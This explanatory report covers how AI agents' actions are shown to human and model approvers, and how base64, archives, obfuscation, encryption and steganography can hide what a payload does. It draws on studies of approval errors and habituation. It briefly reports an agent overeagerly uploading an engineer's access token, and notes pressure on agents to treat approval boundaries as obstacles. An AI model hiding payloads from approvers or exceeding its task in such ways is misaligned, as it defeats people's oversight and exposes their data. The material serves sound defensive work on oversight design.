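# Encoded and Hidden Content in AI Agent Actions, and What Human Approvers Can Judge

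## How an agent's action reaches an approver

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Each request to a tool, including all its arguments, is an action, which developers also call a "tool call". An action's payload is the command, code, text or data that will be run or sent. Agents can delete files, spend money and send private data to strangers, so many products pause before certain actions and ask for permission. The approver is whoever answers, usually the person at the keyboard, though some products now use a second AI model.

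The arrangement relies on the approver being able to tell from the prompt what the action will do. This is easiest when the content is plain text, but agents also send photographs, compressed folders, compiled programs and encoded strings that only software can turn back into words. Sometimes the prompt only names the file that contains the payload. The problem is older than AI agents, and Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, traces it to digital signatures, where the document on the screen has to match the one that the signature covers, and to banking devices that show a payment's details on a separate display without routing them through a computer that an intruder might control.

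### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run greet.sh, a script whose only line is `echo hello`, which prints the word "hello". The model produces a structured request rather than acting on the computer itself, and the client, the program around the model, passes that request to a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a schema for its inputs (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026) names the tool `search` and sets its one argument, `q`, to `otters`. To run greet.sh, the request would name the shell, a tool that runs typed commands, and the argument would be `bash greet.sh`.

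Next, the client checks whether the action needs approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask, according to OpenAI. Codex runs an action without asking an approver if the sandbox allows it and the policy doesn't require approval.

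If the client has to ask for approval, it creates a prompt. Turning the real action into the form an approver sees is called rendering. It matters because most approvers know only what the rendering shows them about the action. If the approver says yes, the client passes the request to the tool and the command runs. If the approver refuses, the agent is told and can try something else. OpenAI instructs Codex to respond to a refusal from its model approver by finding a materially safer path, or else stopping to ask the user.

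### Four layers of one action

Even an action as small as the greeting has four layers, and an approver may see any one of them without the others.

| Layer | In the greeting example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Print a greeting" | The agent |
| Literal call | `bash greet.sh` | The agent; the tool receives exactly this |
| Referenced content | `echo hello`, the one line in greet.sh | Whoever last wrote the file |
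| Effect | "hello" appears on the screen; no file changes, nothing leaves the machine | The computer, at the moment of running |

The description needs the most care because it is the easiest layer to read. A shell request in Claude Code has separate fields for the command and a description of it, and Anthropic suggests that developers show both to the user before the user allows or rejects the action. According to Anthropic, the model supplies both fields, so the plain-English description comes from the same system that is requesting permission. The description will often be accurate, but the format does not require it to match the command. Weng proposes having a separate program generate the approval prompt from the real action and showing the agent's own account only as labelled, untrusted text.

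The literal call does not have this weakness, because it is exactly what the tool will receive. An earlier specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before making the call, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. But even a complete and accurate display of `bash greet.sh` shows the approver little more than a file name. The commands that will run are in the file, which could be any length and which the agent may have written itself shortly before. Checking tools therefore have to read the file as well. Weng's prototype opens the script and analyses its body. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule for a model that reviews actions. When the agent writes a payload to a file and then runs the file, the reviewing model must evaluate the payload.

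An action's effect is what it changes, reads or sends when it runs, and an approver may not be able to tell this from the text alone. For example, Claude Code's documentation describes a command that deletes a whole folder, with a variable in place of the folder's name. The command is short and any programmer can read it, but if the variable has no assigned value in the conversation that the reviewing model sees, the model can't tell what would be deleted. Claude Code blocks the command by default and lifts the block when the agent sends the same deletion again with the actual path written out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same command to upload code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public.

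Weng lists the effects that an approver ought to learn about: network connections and their destinations, running code that came from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the agent's workspace. A person who can't program could judge most of these. The hard part is working out which of them the literal call would cause, and it gets harder when the payload is not in plain text.

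### What a reader needs in order to undo each kind of concealment

**Encoding** rewrites data in other symbols using a public, reversible method. Anyone can get the right decoder and undo the encoding without knowing a secret.

The most familiar encoding in agents' actions is base64, which turns any data into ordinary printable characters. It takes the data three bytes at a time. Three bytes are 24 bits, and 24 bits split evenly into four groups of six. Six bits can have 2⁶ = 64 values, so an alphabet of 64 characters (capital and small letters, digits, and two signs) covers every case. The first three letters of `echo hello` go like this:

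- "ech" in bits: 01100101 01100011 01101000
- the same 24 bits in sixes: 011001 010110 001101 101000
- as numbers: 25, 22, 13, 40
- in the base64 alphabet, which counts from A = 0: Z, W, N, o

Every three bytes become four characters, so *n* bytes become 4 × ⌈*n*/3⌉ characters, where the brackets mean rounding up. `echo hello` is 10 bytes long, counting the space. That makes three full groups and one byte left over, hence 4 × 4 = 16 characters, and two equals signs fill the gap at the end. An approver who sees the payload before decoding gets this:

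`ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`

and after decoding, this:

`echo hello`

Decoding loses nothing and requires no guessing. Before decoding, an approver with some experience might recognise the style of the string and see that it is short, but little else. After decoding, they can read the text, but they still need to know where it is going, because a shell would run `echo hello` as a command, while in the body of an email it is just two words.

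**Compression** also needs only a public decoder to undo. It saves space by storing repeated content once, roughly like writing "hello, forty times" instead of forty hellos. Hardly anyone could decode it by eye, and the decoded result may be a folder of thousands of files, which may be more than the approver has time to read.

**Obfuscation** rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. For example, it might change `total = price * quantity` to `a = b * c`. No decoder can restore the original names, because the new text doesn't contain them, so the reader has to work out what the code is for from its behaviour. Compiled programs are hard to read in much the same way, although a compiler's purpose is to produce something a processor can run, not to hide the code. Weng gives opaque compiled programs as the standard example of content that no decoder can reliably classify.

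**Encryption** makes content unreadable without a key, even when the method is public. Anyone with the key can recover the original immediately. An approver without it may learn the message's length and destination, but cannot recover the content with any practical amount of effort.

**Steganography** hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, called the cover. A mild and very old form is the acrostic, such as a poem whose lines begin with the letters of someone's name. A block of base64 looks encoded, but an approver who reads a sensible poem may see no reason to check it for a hidden message. To find the message, they need to know that there is something to look for, and they may also need a method or a key.

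### Why honest agents send unreadable payloads

Much of this content appears in ordinary work, where no one is trying to hide anything. Tool requests commonly travel as JSON, a text format that cannot hold raw image data, so an agent that attaches a photograph will normally send it as base64. A photograph of three million bytes becomes four million characters, which no approver will read. An agent that sends a colleague a project folder will compress it into an archive first, as a person would. An agent asked to build a program will produce the compiled file the user wanted.

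An access token is a string that proves to an online service that its holder is allowed access. Services make tokens random so that they are hard to guess, so decoding one may reveal nothing a person could judge. An approver needs to know whose token it is and where it is going, because the same characters would appear in a proper login. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness.

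Weng's measurements suggest that being unable to inspect an action can be a poor guide to whether it is malicious. The prototype marks an action "uninspectable" when it cannot establish what the action does, and it did this more often for everyday commands than for abusive ones. Weng ran it on 28,798 example commands from a community guide to everyday tool use, and it marked 87.0% of them uninspectable. On a separate catalogue of 1,330 ways to abuse standard tools, it marked 792 commands uninspectable, or about 60%, and found a specific danger in another 405. These figures don't show how common encoded or hidden content is, because most of the everyday commands were legible text, and 83.4% of the everyday collection was marked uninspectable only because the tool was not on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Weng did not measure how often honest agents send payloads that a person couldn't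 read.

### Human approvers and model approvers

A model approver is an AI model that approves or rejects actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions that fixed rules have not already settled. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor. Codex has an equivalent, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The same actions need approval as before, but a separate agent decides instead of the person. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

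Anthropic's model approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's literal calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of calls and the output of tools. When its engineers restored the agent's messages and the tool output, the approver did worse on a test set of real overeager actions. When they showed it only the calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. OpenAI's model approver sees the exact request, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks.

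Guidance for human approvers tends to favor giving them more context. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls it a common mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. AWS says this turns review into a formality. Anthropic's result doesn't refute this, because it concerns a model and its set of overeager actions had only 52 cases. But the agent's reasoning is also its case for approval, and people can be persuaded too. Showing reviewers the possible consequences is safer, as long as something other than the agent works them out.

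People still approve some actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its model approver blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What human review is for

Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a person should always be able to deny a tool call. AWS recommends that agents pause for approval only where human judgment changes the outcome, arguing that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping (people approve nearly all the prompts they get). As a baseline, AWS would let an agent read data freely, have one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also recommends logging who approved what and when.

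*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and override or stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve each action. The requirement most relevant to encoded payloads is correct interpretation, for which providers must take into account the available interpretation tools, which would seem to include a decoder.

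Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and running commands does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. The article also does not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

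## How well people judge actions they can read

People approve many harmful actions even when the approval prompt shows the action in plain text. Their error rate on readable actions is a baseline for measuring how encoding and compression affect review. An approver may refuse an unreadable payload out of suspicion, but can't judge its content any better than if it were readable.

### A game with 409,000 decisions

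*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake. Wauters recorded more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were harmful, and the average player missed a third of them.

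| Kind of harmful command | Example | Share that players missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed commands that read stored passwords three times as often as they missed commands that would wreck the machine. A command to delete everything looks dangerous to most programmers. Reading a password file takes the same everyday command as reading any other file, so they can recognize the danger only from the file's name.

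Players also blocked harmless actions. They refused 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server, 45% of requests to clear out old build files, and 43% of requests to stop a program occupying a network port. Wauters picked these commands because players blocked them so often, so the figures don't show how often players blocked safe commands on average. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one safe command in five. Another 7% approved every prompt.

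People can't judge some commands from their text alone. For example, 45.9% of players approved a command that prints the settings file of the user's shell. The file is harmless on many computers, but some developers keep access keys in it.

The error rate in the game could be higher or lower than in real work. A third of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect some, so they were probably more suspicious than a developer in the middle of a project. But they were also under time pressure and had only points to lose. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of threat than for predicting how many threats a developer would miss at work.

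### Harm behind a familiar script name

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. npm is a standard tool for JavaScript projects, and `npm run` starts a script stored in the project under a short name. As with `bash greet.sh`, the instructions are in a file. Three of the game's 37 harmful commands worked this way, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other commands in the style of exfiltration (sending private data to outsiders).

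The players could have read the script behind `npm run analyze`, including the part that sent data to an outside server, in the game's history log just above the prompt. Wauters takes the result as a sign that people don't read the log closely. But they may have read it and found the script plausible, because the server's address sounded like an ordinary reporting service for that tool. Moving the script into the prompt would help people who never looked at the log, but it might do little for those who looked and found nothing wrong.

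The comparison isn't controlled either, because Wauters didn't test the same payload with and without a script name in front of it. Developers often run scripts with names like "setup" and "deploy", and some players may have approved them from habit.

Prompts like these also cause problems outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. One prompt asked only to run a Python set-up script.

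### Experiments with agents' requests

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software, 34 of whom had to approve every action of a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's office tasks and varied what the prompt contained.

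| Study | What the approver saw | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command, in the middle of coding work | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | Half | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact arguments as well | Half | 43.3% | 10.0% |

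Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the players of Wauters' game caught two-thirds. The testers probably did worse because they weren't looking for a threat. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about permission prompts. They also weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would at work. Anthropic published the result when it made its model approver the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, the size of the gap is a reason not to rely on tests in which people expect an attack.

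Each prompt in Yan's study described the action in ordinary words rather than shell commands, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants still approved two in five of the actions that nobody had requested. Of the 34 participants, seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, 12 let it read private messages and 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted, since a traveller could be glad of the call to the airport without having asked for it. Yan treats a person's preferences as separate from what the task authorised. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

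The 55% that Hossain and colleagues found partly reflects missing information. Their basic prompt left out the user's original instructions, and about two-thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only in light of earlier steps, so participants often had no way to know which requests were unsafe. Showing the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals and increased the median decision time from 16.3 to 23.4 seconds. Only 20 people used each version of the prompt, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

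### Noticing a prompt and understanding it

Researchers found the same difficulties with smartphones. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or text messages, before the user installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Another 42% of the laboratory group didn't know the list existed.

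Many people misunderstood the permissions they read. Felt and colleagues gave survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice. The screen's design seemed to cause some of the errors. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

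Developers who use coding agents are better placed than these phone users to judge an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that asking for approval is workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer who can read shell commands. Anthropic does not expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and instead runs that agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own.

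### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Felt and colleagues saw early signs of it in three participants, who said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight.

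Vance and colleagues then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. By the end, about 55% of people whose warnings always looked the same still heeded them, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing, according to Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*. A new colour or a moving box can bring a person's attention back to a prompt, but they still have to understand the command in it.

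Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a method similar to Anthropic's. Participants clicked through the same dialog many times in quick succession. When the researchers then changed the text, only 14% noticed immediately.

With agents, the clearest sign of habituation comes from Anthropic's testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. In Wauters' game, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, although Wauters notes that they were running out of time by then.

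Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful. In a second group, a model decided the routine actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that reviewed every action. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and a developer can face hundreds in a session.

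A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which another person normally reviews before it goes in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable.

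Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the other direction, with the share of agents' accepted pull requests that no person had reviewed falling from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a review but each review is lighter. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse depending on how reviews are counted. For example, whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than human work depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

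### Careful code reviewers and quick approvals

Someone reviewing code can return to it later, but someone approving an action has to predict what a command will do, often while busy with something else. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both tasks. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

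The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without much review. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% of all respondents for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving familiar, low-risk actions quickly can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues don't treat it as a mistake. The answers are self-reported, so they can't show how many harmful actions developers approved.

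Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This link between awareness and less careful review remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt the agent instead of studying each request, though they didn't test this.

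Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without a close look. These four included destructive commands and reading sensitive files. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made developers more careful or whether they were more careful to begin with.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its August announcement gave a newer figure of 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts without thinking. That may be right, given how its testers behaved, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because even a perfect approver would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

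Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that an agent produces 10,000 prompts and ten of them are harmful. Suppose also that the approver misses a third of the harmful actions, as in Wauters' game, and blocks 10% of the safe ones, close to the rate Hossain and colleagues observed.

- Of the 10 harmful actions, the approver blocks 6.7 on average and lets 3.3 through.
- Of the 9,990 safe actions, the approver blocks 999.
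- That makes 1,005.7 blocks, and 6.7 ÷ 1,005.7 is about 0.7%, so roughly one block in 150 stops a real threat.

With the game's mix of 34% harmful commands, about 77% of the same approver's blocks would be correct. At work, almost all of their blocks would be unnecessary, and they would have few chances to learn what a real threat looks like.

By the same arithmetic, a 93% approval rate is little evidence of how many harmful actions an approver catches. If an approver blocks 7% of the safe actions, the overall approval rate is 92.9% when they also catch all ten harmful ones and 93.0% when they catch none. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point is too small to notice in usage data.

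Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back on some things. But a plan is a proposal about how to do the work, and people have many reasons to change a safe one. The prompts also aren't a random sample of what agents do, because 62% of users have at some point turned off prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often, which isn't counted in the approval rate.

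In the worked example, the share of blocks that stop a real threat depends far more on false blocks than on missed threats. If an approver caught all ten harmful actions but still blocked 10% of the safe ones, one block in 101 would stop a real threat. If the approver still missed a third of the harmful actions but blocked just 1% of the safe ones, the share would rise to one in 16.

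## Encoded, compressed, compiled and encrypted content

People miss harmful actions even when they can read them. If the payload is a base64 string, an archive or a compiled program, someone has to turn it back into readable form before an approver can judge it. How hard this is depends partly on what information the original conversion removed. Base64 encoding removes none, while a compiler usually discards most names and all comments.

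| Content | What the reader needs | What comes back | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public encoding | The right decoder | The exact original | Encode it again and compare |
| Nested encodings and archives | Several decoders in the right order, and room for the output | The exact original, perhaps thousands of files | Compare it with the archive's stored checksums |
| Minified or obfuscated code | Time and skill, or a capable AI model | The behaviour, but not the original names | Try both versions on the same inputs |
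| Compiled program | A decompiler, then time and skill | Approximate source code | Try both versions on the same inputs |
| Encrypted data | The key | The exact original, or almost nothing without the key | Many modern formats detect a wrong key |

Encrypted content, in the last row, is the hardest to read only for people who lack the key. An approver who has the key can decrypt a letter in a second but might need a day to understand a compiled program.

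### Encodings and archives

Besides base64, agents' actions often contain hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two symbols, and percent-encoding, which web addresses use for characters such as spaces (`hello%20world`). Software decodes both instantly and exactly. Recognising that a string is encoded can be harder. Every four-letter English word is valid base64, so a decoder will accept the word `data` and return a "u", a byte that isn't an ordinary character, and a "Z". A tool that decoded everything it could would fill the prompt with nonsense, so it has to check whether the output looks like text or a known type of file.

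An encoded string can also contain another encoded string, for example when a program encodes an email that already has a base64 attachment. Encoding `echo hello` in base64 produces 16 characters, and encoding the result again produces 24. A tool that decodes those 24 characters only once shows the approver another unreadable string. The tool has to keep decoding until it reaches something readable or no decoder fits. With base64 this always ends, because each round of decoding shortens the string by at least a quarter.

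Zip's usual compression method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte archive could hold a gigabyte. Tools therefore need a limit on how much they unpack, and a tool that reaches its limit should mark the archive uninspectable rather than show the first part as if it were the whole. When an archive has too many files to read, a list of their names and sizes helps somewhat. Approvers can usually see the file names in a password-protected zip archive without the password.

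### Detecting unreadable content by its entropy

Software can often detect packed or scrambled content without decoding it, by measuring its entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced this measure in 1948. It gives the average number of bits per symbol needed to record a text, given how often each symbol occurs:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the text that one symbol makes up, and Σ means adding the results for all the different symbols. Some examples:

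- `aaaa` has one symbol, with *p* = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, H = 0.
- `abab` has two symbols, each with *p* = ½, so H = 1 bit per character.
- In `hello`, the letter "l" has *p* = 0.4 and the other three letters have *p* = 0.2, so H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.92 bits per character.
- Base64 has 64 symbols. If all are equally common, H = 64 × (1/64) × 6 = 6 bits per character, which is the most base64 can carry.
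- A byte has 256 possible values, so the maximum for a file is log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte.

English prose has an entropy of a little over 4 bits per character, so a long passage near 6 is probably not prose. Compressed files approach 8 bits per byte because the compressor has already used the obvious patterns to shrink the file. Encrypted files also approach 8 because cipher designers want the output to look random. A holiday photograph, a zipped project folder and an encrypted list of passwords can therefore have nearly the same entropy. An approver can tell from high entropy that a file is compressed or encrypted, but not whether it is secret. Companies that scan outgoing files have the same problem.

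Entropy is even less informative for short strings. A 16-character string can't score above log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, however random it is. The base64 version of `echo hello` scores 3.4, which is lower than a page of English.

A file's opening bytes are often more useful, because many formats start with a fixed signature, such as the letters PK that normally begin a zip archive. Anyone can put those letters at the start of a file, so the tool should also try to unpack it. If the unpacked files match the checksums in the archive, the tool has recovered the packed contents and can inspect them.

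### How people read obfuscated code

Minified code is the mildest kind of rewritten code. Web developers remove the spaces and shorten the names in their scripts so that pages load faster. Software can restore the layout but not the original names. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (2013), Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues ran five experiments with 74 students at four universities to measure how much meaningless names and another kind of obfuscation slow readers down.

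The students worked on two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a car-racing game and a chat program. They answered two questions about how each program worked, such as how many pixels wide the entrance to the refuelling area was. Then they made two changes, such as giving the car fuel that never ran out. Some students had ordinary decompiled code, while others had code with meaningless names or with opaque predicates.

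An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same result, though a reader can't easily tell that it does. A simple example is "*n* × (*n* + 1) is even", which is true for every whole number. Code that runs only when this condition is false will never run, but a reader who doesn't notice that has to study the code anyway. The predicates in the experiments were much harder to recognize, and adding them roughly tripled the length of the programs.

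| Students | Code | Questions answered correctly | Average time per correct answer | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's students | Clear | 11 of 18 | 7.4 min | 15 of 18 |
| | Renamed | 8 of 20 | 19.0 min | 8 of 20 |
| 22 PhD students | Clear | 23 of 38 | 4.8 min | 33 of 38 |
| | Renamed | 27 of 44 | 12.5 min | 24 of 40 |
| 16 master's students | Clear | 20 of 32 | 4.2 min | 21 of 32 |
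| | Opaque predicates | 19 of 28 | 5.2 min | 22 of 28 |

Renaming was the simpler technique, but it hindered students more because they found it harder to locate the relevant part of a program without meaningful names. Opaque predicates hindered them less because they could run the program and see which parts were active. The remaining two experiments compared the techniques directly. In one, 13 bachelor's students found both very hard. They made no successful changes in 17 attempts on renamed code, and two in 21 attempts on code with opaque predicates.

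The PhD students answered 61% of the questions correctly whether the code was clear or renamed, but renaming more than doubled the time their correct answers took. A reader with enough time can often understand obfuscated code, but approvers tend to decide within seconds, as in Yan's study. The students also knew which feature they were looking for, whereas an approver checking a script for harm doesn't know what form the harm would take, or whether there is any.

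Hiding the data can slow readers down too. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 15 students worked on two lottery programs. Each student saw one program in clear form and the other with several variables merged into one large number. Merging the variables cut the number of successful tasks per unit of time by a factor of six.

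*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to an approver's position, because participants had to predict what code would do without running it. Fifty computer science undergraduates read functions of fewer than 15 lines and tried to give the exact output for a given input. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original code and 31.1% of the time with code that had both new names and a rearranged order of execution. Obfuscation also added about a minute to the average time of 140 seconds. Most answers were wrong even for short, unobfuscated code, although an approver seldom needs to know a program's exact output.

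The averages don't show how results differed between two programming languages. From the original code to the heaviest obfuscation, accuracy fell from 43% to 16% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 48% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python readers traced the code more carefully without the familiar names. Each of these figures rests on about 60 answers, so the rise could also be due to chance.

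In one version, the researchers replaced the names with plausible but wrong ones, so that a function for a number sequence might be called `smoothArea`. Students who answered this version correctly took longer than those who got it wrong, whereas in most other versions they were faster. The quick readers had probably trusted the names. Players in Wauters' game may also have trusted the name when they approved a script called "analyze".

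### Rice's theorem

An automatic checker could save people this work, but no checker can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, applies to questions about what a program does rather than how its text looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for all programs.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. Take any program P and write a new program with two steps:

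1. Run P with file deletion switched off.
2. If P finishes, delete a file.

The new program deletes a file only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program P will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. For example, if P searched all the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stopped when it found one, a perfect checker for deleted files would settle the conjecture.

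The theorem applies equally to clear and obfuscated code, but not to decoding base64 or unpacking an archive, because these are fixed procedures that always finish.

It is also much less of a problem for approvers than it may sound. The theorem rules out a checker that correctly returns yes or no for every program, but a checker can return "uninspectable" for some programs and be correct whenever it returns yes or no. Many commands that agents run are easy to check. `echo hello` has no loops or conditions, and a script that copies three files is a list of steps.

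A checker can also look for any instruction that could delete a file, which is easier than working out whether the program will delete one. If there is no such instruction, and the program can't load or create further code, it can't delete a file. If there is one, the checker can block the program or pass it to a person. Some of these blocks will be false, because the instruction may be in a part that never runs. False blocks can be common, as they were for everyday commands in Weng's prototype, though a longer list of trusted tools would reduce them.

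Rice's theorem also concerns what a program might ever do, with no time limit. But someone can run a copy of a program in isolation for one minute, on one particular input, and see whether it deletes a file.

### What AI models recover

AI models can now do much of this reading. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small open models on the students' 20 prediction tasks. The best, a seven-billion-parameter model from January 2025, was right 63.8% of the time on the original code and 56.2% on the most heavily obfuscated version, well above the students on both. It did worst on code with misleading names, at 51.8%. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these scores are little evidence of how often a wrong name would mislead them.

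*JsDeObsBench* (2025) tests models on a larger scale, with 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs whose originals are known and 4,515 malicious ones. It reports that language models simplified the code 1.72 times as well as existing tools, according to its score. But code can become simpler without becoming more accurate. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder, improved a measure of readability by about 41% on compiled programs with fake branches, while the score for preserving the code's meaning rose only from 71.0% to 73.3%.

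Stronger models can match skilled people on small compiled programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two programs that human analysts had already worked on, and scored their understanding of each out of seven points. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts, or higher, on both programs. One program combined base64, encryption and a simple form of compression, so a model can work through several layers when the program contains what it needs to undo them.

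Both programs were small. The strong models tended to fetch code from all over a program and rarely returned to it. This works only if everything fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Doria and colleagues compared the size of 4,000 real programs with a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words). Between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too large, even after decompiling.

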